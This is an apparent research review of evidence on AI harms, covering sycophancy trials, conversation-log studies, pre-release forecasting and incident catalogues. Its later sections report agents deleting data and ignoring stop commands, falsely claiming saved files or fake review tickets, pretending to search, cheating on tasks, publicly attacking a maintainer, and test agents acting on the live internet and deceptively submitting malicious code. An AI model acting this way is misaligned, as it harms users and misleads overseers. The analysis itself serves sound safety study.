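| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
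| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Average satisfaction was 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI clearly changed.

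The proposed explanation is that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This fits the results, but the experiment did not vary the gap independently, so something else could have lowered satisfaction. Whatever the cause, people were slightly less happy with their social lives but did not withdraw from them.

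In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether talking to the sycophantic AI made people blame the friends and relatives they discussed. Compared with the neutral AI, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking. This makes it more likely that disapproving replies caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but it is not conclusive, because a person can stop blaming someone else and still feel no need to apologise.

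### Personalised and companionable models

A model that remembers its users might influence them more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

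Personalisation made little difference. Participants did not feel closer to the personalised versions, feel more regret about sharing information with them, or accept more of their impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. However, the number of personal details in messages rose faster among participants using the version with memory than in the group without personalisation. A study that relied on questionnaires would have missed this, because these participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

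Akbulut and colleagues also report that, after five days, people using the version with memory or the non-personalised version were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar, but the study by Akbulut and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships might have had the same effect.

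Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied models that behave like companions. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to create five versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from colder to friendlier. Making the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. For the study, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either politics or their emotional lives.

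People who used the friendlier versions were six points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But their emotional health was the same as that of people who used the colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05), and their social health did not differ significantly (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of friendliness over a month.

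People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study in which people had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics improved emotional health and discussing emotional matters had no effect. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm, though they did not assign people to the two studies at random.

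Kirk and colleagues measured attachment through behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately friendly model, but on average people said goodbye to the friendlier models no more often than to the colder ones. The friendlier models' effect on attachment was therefore clearer in people's reports than in their behaviour, although people may also say goodbye out of politeness.

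### Acting on the advice

The trial that came closest to measuring changes in people's lives did not vary sycophancy. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults for the UK AI Security Institute. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported what they had done.

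Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. The figure was above 60% even for the highest-stakes advice. These figures do not measure how much the advice changed what people did, though Luettgau and colleagues take them as evidence of strong influence on behaviour. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor, and whose chatbot agreed, could truthfully say she had followed its advice. This problem is worse for sycophantic advice, which often endorses what the user already intends to do. Measuring its influence would require recording people's plans before the conversation and independently checking what they did afterwards.

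Luettgau and colleagues also had an AI grader score the conversations for sycophancy. The overall score was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model flattered them, but the way participants wrote may have prompted the flattery.

The advice did not make people feel better in the long run. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was no longer detectable at follow-up. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being at follow-up, but not beyond the level of the control group.

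Luettgau and colleagues then looked for individuals whose mental health had got worse. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or showed a marked increase in symptoms. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies, because some people's mental health gets worse over any period of a few weeks. Without this control group, the cases might have looked like harm from AI advice.

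That comparison cannot rule out a modest amount of harm. The control group included about one in nine participants, roughly 240 people at follow-up. The margin of error on the difference in rates is therefore about three and a half percentage points, so an increase from 7% to 9% could easily have gone undetected.

### Small averages and vulnerable users

A small average effect can mean that everyone changes a little or that a few people change a lot. Suppose that sycophantic advice has no effect on 99 users in 100 and lowers the mental health of the other one by two standard deviations. Among a million users, 10,000 would be seriously worse off, but the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial with 1,000 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, so it would very probably miss this one. Detecting it with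 the same reliability would take about 78,000 participants.

Counting the people who deteriorate is more efficient than comparing averages. If everyone in the affected 1% crossed a clinical threshold, and the usual rate of deterioration was 7%, the rate would rise to 8%. A trial would need about 22,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. None of these trials recruited nearly that many, but a company with millions of users could.

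Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each participant's feelings changed over the month. About 23% came to like the AI less while growing sadder about conversations ending, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one, one more showed this pattern. Comparing emotional conversations with a friendlier model to political ones with a colder model gave one more for every 11. These figures are called the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but no one had shown that these people were harmed. The classification depended only on whether each feeling tended to rise or fall, so a small change could put someone in the group.

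Some evidence suggests that ordinary effects do not fall mainly on a vulnerable few. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects persisted after they accounted for personality and demographics. But differences between subgroups are harder to detect than overall effects, and neither test compared people in a mental health crisis with everyone else. A slight loss of social satisfaction could be widespread even if severe harm is rare and concentrated.

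If a trial excludes people in crisis, recruiting more participants will not help it detect severe harm, because nobody who might be badly harmed is in the sample. A trial can also miss severe harm without formally excluding anyone. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation with a general sample, partly for ethical reasons. They also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one such reply. In a pilot of the personalisation study, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions before the main trial. These precautions were right, but they removed some of the behaviour most likely to hurt participants.

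Dropout can also hide harm. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of those assigned to an AI did not complete every session, and the personalisation study analysed only people who finished all five days. Dropout rates were similar across the versions of the AI, which makes it less likely that dropout skewed the averages, but those rates would barely change if a few people left because they were distressed.

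The lawsuits over suicides and delusions concern prolonged use by people in distress, which none of these trials reproduced. The trials also used older models. Ibrahim et al. and Luettgau et al. used 2024 versions of GPT-4o that predate the sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how a more sycophantic system affects people who use it for months while unwell.

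No ethics board would let researchers give a more sycophantic chatbot to heavy users who already turn to one for emotional support, but a trial could test a less sycophantic version. With the users' consent, a company could give that version to a randomly chosen half of them and offer everyone the same help in a crisis. If that half did better than the other over several months, the difference would be an estimate of the harm done by the ordinary version.

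## Records of conversations with deployed systems

Developers have records of what people type to their chatbots, including the long conversations and users in crisis that trials leave out. These logs also show the total amount of use, which incident collections lack, so developers can estimate how often problems occur.

### From raw traffic to a rate

A log study usually starts with a random sample of conversations. Software removes names and account details, an AI model grades each conversation against written definitions, and people check the grader's work on a small set of examples. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this method to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on four-level scales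 from "none" to "severe" and summarized what it found. The researchers grouped these summaries to study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

In the human checks, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" counts as agreement. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

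False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of a crisis, and a grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the reported rate would be about 11 times the true rate. Human reviewers could correct this by reading a sample of the flagged messages, but that takes time and reduces users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Reviewers also disagree with one another. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

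### Users in crisis

That clinical review was part of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimated how many users show signs of serious distress:

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

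The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two rows correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

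These counts of people in trouble do not show that ChatGPT caused the trouble or made it worse. Many of these users would have been in crisis without it, and it may have helped some of them. The model's replies are more relevant to harm. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates themselves, so readers cannot work out how many such replies remained. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

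### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

Sharma and colleagues looked for a subtler harm, which they call disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorting a person's view of reality if Claude confirms her delusion about a government plot.

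That kind of severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The false belief usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion, received emphatic validation from Claude, and built on the answer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, an average over all traffic understates how common the potential was in higher-risk topics.

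The researchers also searched for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and came back to write things like "I regretted it instantly". Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and the summary of these cases mentions financial losses, damaged relationships and legal jeopardy. Most of this second group still believed the theory.

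This study comes closer to counting realized harm than any other log study described here. But nobody contacted the users or verified their accounts, and there was no comparison group, which matters because someone going through a breakup can write a regrettable message without a chatbot's help. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a probable lower bound, because many people never return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out. That is plausible, but false positives by the grader would inflate the figures. If the grader wrongly found a regretted action in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

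User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred the sycophantic replies.

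Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was gradual overall, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The releases don't necessarily explain the increase, because people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes would also have declined, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

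### Checking logs against a trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to resolve these ambiguities by studying logs and running an experiment in parallel. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence, or a chatbot calling its user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses.

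Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, while a few in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations. The classifiers' results matched users' own reports reasonably well. In a group of about 400 users with survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional use in their chats.

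Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the experiment. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

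Conversation logs and an experiment gave different results for voice mode. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not show clearly more emotional signs than text users, and in some analyses they showed fewer. Phang and colleagues infer that people who already want an emotional conversation choose voice. The difference in the logs was real, but the logs alone could not show that voice caused it.

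The trial found only small differences. With time spent held constant, voice users ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, and the advantage faded with heavier use. Holding time constant can distort this comparison because the assignment itself affected time spent. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users.

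The most widely quoted finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended more on the AI, even after the analysis accounted for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use, so something else could explain the link. A participant who lost a job or a partner during the month, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen friends less as a result. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest (−0.22), so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the slight overall drop in both loneliness and socialising came from ChatGPT or from the season.

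### What testing missed in GPT-4o

Real use can reveal a problem quickly even when its effects are hard to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

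OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small number of real users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive response from users.

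The trial release to a small group is the most instructive part, because it used conversations with real people and still missed the problem. OpenAI was measuring whether users approved, and a flattering model does well on that. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the flattery worse. Log data would have helped only if someone had graded the conversations for sycophancy. The company's account doesn't include an estimate of how many people, if any, made a bad decision during those few days.

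### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In July 2026 OpenAI published a method for getting evidence from real conversations before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proceed as follows:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off at that point.
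2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader counts each known kind, and its share of the replies becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader measures the real rate, and the researchers compare the two.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because the prompts were real, the new model was far less likely to recognise that it was being tested than in conventional evaluations.

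The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the team registered them before seeing the results, while the tests for the three older models were retrospective. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. The table gives some of them, as cases per 100,000 replies:

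| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
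| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the threefold increase in the first row almost exactly. Its worst failure is in the last row, where the forecast was 21 times too low. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The method forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate more than doubled. This error matters more for users than the one about calculators.

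Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7. The second method assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer than this assumption to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most want to know about those categories, but they cannot tell in advance which ones they will be.

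Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real product, such as tools that worked differently. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may improve the forecasts considerably. The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next.

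The figures cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers excluded temporary chats, where people may discuss what they least want on record. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, employees' chats, business accounts, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The figures leave out software that connects to the models directly and the coding agent Codex, where a false report of finished work might do the most damage.

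Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model therefore simulated the results of the agent's actions. When this model had access to the original session and the matching code, an AI judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accurate forecasts of what agents do require realistic simulations, but this comparison did not measure the accuracy of forecasts.

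The method's audit for new misbehaviour might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o. None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, though two cover emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. A retrospective audit of GPT-5.1 found the calculator trick, the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. One success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

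### What zero cases can rule out

Even a very large sample provides little information about very rare events. If an event has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p, when none are seen, is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large samples it is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

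If nobody found any cases of some behaviour in 1.3 million conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per million. A service with a billion conversations a day could have up to 2,300 cases daily. To show that the rate was below one case a day, a developer would have to examine 3 billion conversations, or three days of traffic, and find none.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the grader never misses a case and that all the conversations are equally relevant. The 1.3 million conversations come from four models, and for GPT-5.4 alone the bound would be 4.3 per million. Williams and colleagues were more cautious about behaviour nobody had thought to look for. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it occurred at least 10 times in the sample, so they could rule out only new types more frequent than about 29 per million, or 29,000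 cases a day at the same scale.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A few thousand overly flattering replies a day would be a small problem among a billion conversations, but the same number of useful answers to people planning a chemical attack would be a catastrophe. For rare and severe failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where such failures are likely, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling. This works only if the developer knows which conversations those are, and old conversations may not contain the requests people will make once a model can do something new.

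### Missing outcomes and restricted access

A conversation log usually doesn't show what the user did afterwards. Someone who asks about a medicine may take it, ask a pharmacist or forget about it, and the log looks the same in each case. A fraudster who drafts a message with a chatbot has no reason to report whether the victim paid. Bengio and colleagues note that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

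Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who expressed regret in a new chat the next day. Linking a person's conversations over time would help. Phang and colleagues did this for their heavy users, but could not tell whether a user became more emotional because of the model or because of something else. To find out what happened to people, researchers would have to ask them, as Luettgau and colleagues did, or link the logs to medical or financial records. Either would require consent, and people who consent may differ from those who don't.

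Developers also decide who can study the logs. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models, and the forecasts they made from them were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they tested this only on OpenAI's models, which also produced the WildChat responses.

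Some outside evaluators get partial access. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. The resulting 50,000 conversations were still simulated, so researchers cannot use them to check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions so that other companies can measure disempowerment in their own traffic, but outsiders cannot run them on that traffic.

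## Deceptive behaviour reported from real use

Outside researchers, who can't search a company's logs, can read what its users post in public. When an AI agent deletes someone's files or reports work it never did, the user may share a screenshot to warn others or ask what went wrong. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X (formerly Twitter). They did the work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

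### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study covers the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers narrowed down the posts as follows:

1. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting misbehaviour or an expression of alarm. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat, since they wanted transcripts as well as users' accounts. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
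2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9.
4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. A single case of deleted emails accounted for 112 posts.

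An incident scores 5 when a transcript or screenshot clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned (contrary to what the user or developer intended) or covert, and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation. But at this score the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor, or the post's credibility is in some doubt. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

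The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore can't explain the whole increase.

### Lost files and invented work

In the most widely shared case, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several commands to stop. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk when it had only kept their contents in its working memory. The user asked twice whether the files were there, and the model said yes both times. The data was lost when the program condensed that memory. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok gave a user ticket numbers and timelines for a human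 review of edits to its online encyclopedia, although it had no access to such a review system.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to reverse, because agents mostly work on code and data that people can restore from backups. There were exceptions. Google's coding tool Antigravity emptied an entire drive, including years of photographs and client work, when a user asked it to clear a cache. Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent a stranger tokens worth about $270,000 after a request for a far smaller sum.

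These are realized harms with identifiable victims, but they are weak evidence of deception. The researchers concede that the more severe cases may have happened because the agent misunderstood its instructions or failed to anticipate the effects of its actions.

The incident that scored 8 looks more strategic. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this. But the attack was entirely public, so it is a better example of an agent pursuing a goal by hostile means than of covert behaviour.

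### How far to trust the count

People can forge a screenshot, or crop out the instruction that led to the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that they told the grader to reject jokes, advertising and implausible evidence, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They compare their records to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, where patients' reports of suspected reactions to medicines may be wrong individually but can still reveal patterns together. This is a fair defence if the aim is to discover new kinds of problem, but it is less convincing for counting incidents, because even a cautious grader sees only what the user chose to show. Contacting the users, which the researchers suggest for some purposes, would be a better check.

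The researchers tested the grader on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This doesn't quite show that the model is more reliable than a person, because a consensus of two people is less erratic than either of them and so easier to match, and because the researchers had chosen this model for doing best of nine on the same posts.

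A test on 52 hand-picked posts also can't show how often the grader errs across 183,420 posts, nearly all of which should score below 5. If it wrongly scored one post in 500 at 5 or higher, those errors would account for about 370 of the 895 posts that qualified. A constant error rate wouldn't explain the growth, though, because false positives would have risen only as fast as the number of posts screened.

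The 698 incidents include some ordinary errors. The researchers write that Antigravity misinterpreted the request to clear the cache, yet they counted the case. They also counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although in their own notes they describe two as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. The effect on the total is tiny, but they checked by hand only the groups with three or more posts.

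Scheming requires both misalignment and concealment, but the 698 incidents counted as "scheming-related" needed to show only one of these, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong database can qualify. Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend the wider category because such behaviour may precede something worse. They think some of the incidents were scheming, mostly on a small scale, but that it is hard to be sure about any one of them. They don't report how many incidents showed both properties, so 698 is not a count of scheming incidents.

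The growth could also come from people giving agents more work. OpenClaw and several models designed for agents came out during the study, and heavier use produces more failures even if the failure rate stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate this effect from a greater propensity to scheme or from changes in what people report. Their statistical tests rule out chance, and the increase persists when they adjust for the number of posts, but that is a poor substitute for the number of tasks people gave to agents, which is missing. The explanation matters less for the total harm, because if agents destroy five times as many databases, roughly five times as many people lose data, whatever the failure rate.

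X also over-represents software developers and AI enthusiasts. Many people who encounter such behaviour never post about it, and employees may not be allowed to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore consider the true number almost certainly higher than 698. If they mean all the cases that occurred, they are very likely right, even if some of the 698 are mistakes.

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, most of them posted by software developers. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 in July, almost double June's count. But the original study found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the observatory has changed its method, the monthly count fell by about half by June and then recovered, which doesn't look like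 the steady growth of the first five months.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and draws on evaluators and developers instead of the public. It lists 44 cases, at the latest count, in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
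| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened during real use, but its own 18 happened in tests. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but the 18 are not typical because they are the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Nearly half of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's documents, perhaps only because Anthropic published more.

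METR grades each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and on deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier. These scales are more useful for judging danger than the nine-point score used for the posts on X, which mainly measures how good the evidence is.

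Twenty-five of the cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases if someone had applied it.

That is reassuring about these 44 cases, but METR could list only cases that somebody had noticed. An agent that had hidden what it did would probably not appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges this and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The undisclosed material may be extensive. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

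### An evaluation that became an incident

Monitoring can also catch an agent too late to stop it from acting. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

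The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It declared a security incident, but under the OECD's definition this was a near miss, unless the deception itself counts as process harm. AISI credits human vigilance and ordinary good practice for preventing harm, and adds that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided.

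Unlike the posts on X, these cases come from a known number of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. However, the runs were not independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake only partly explains the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

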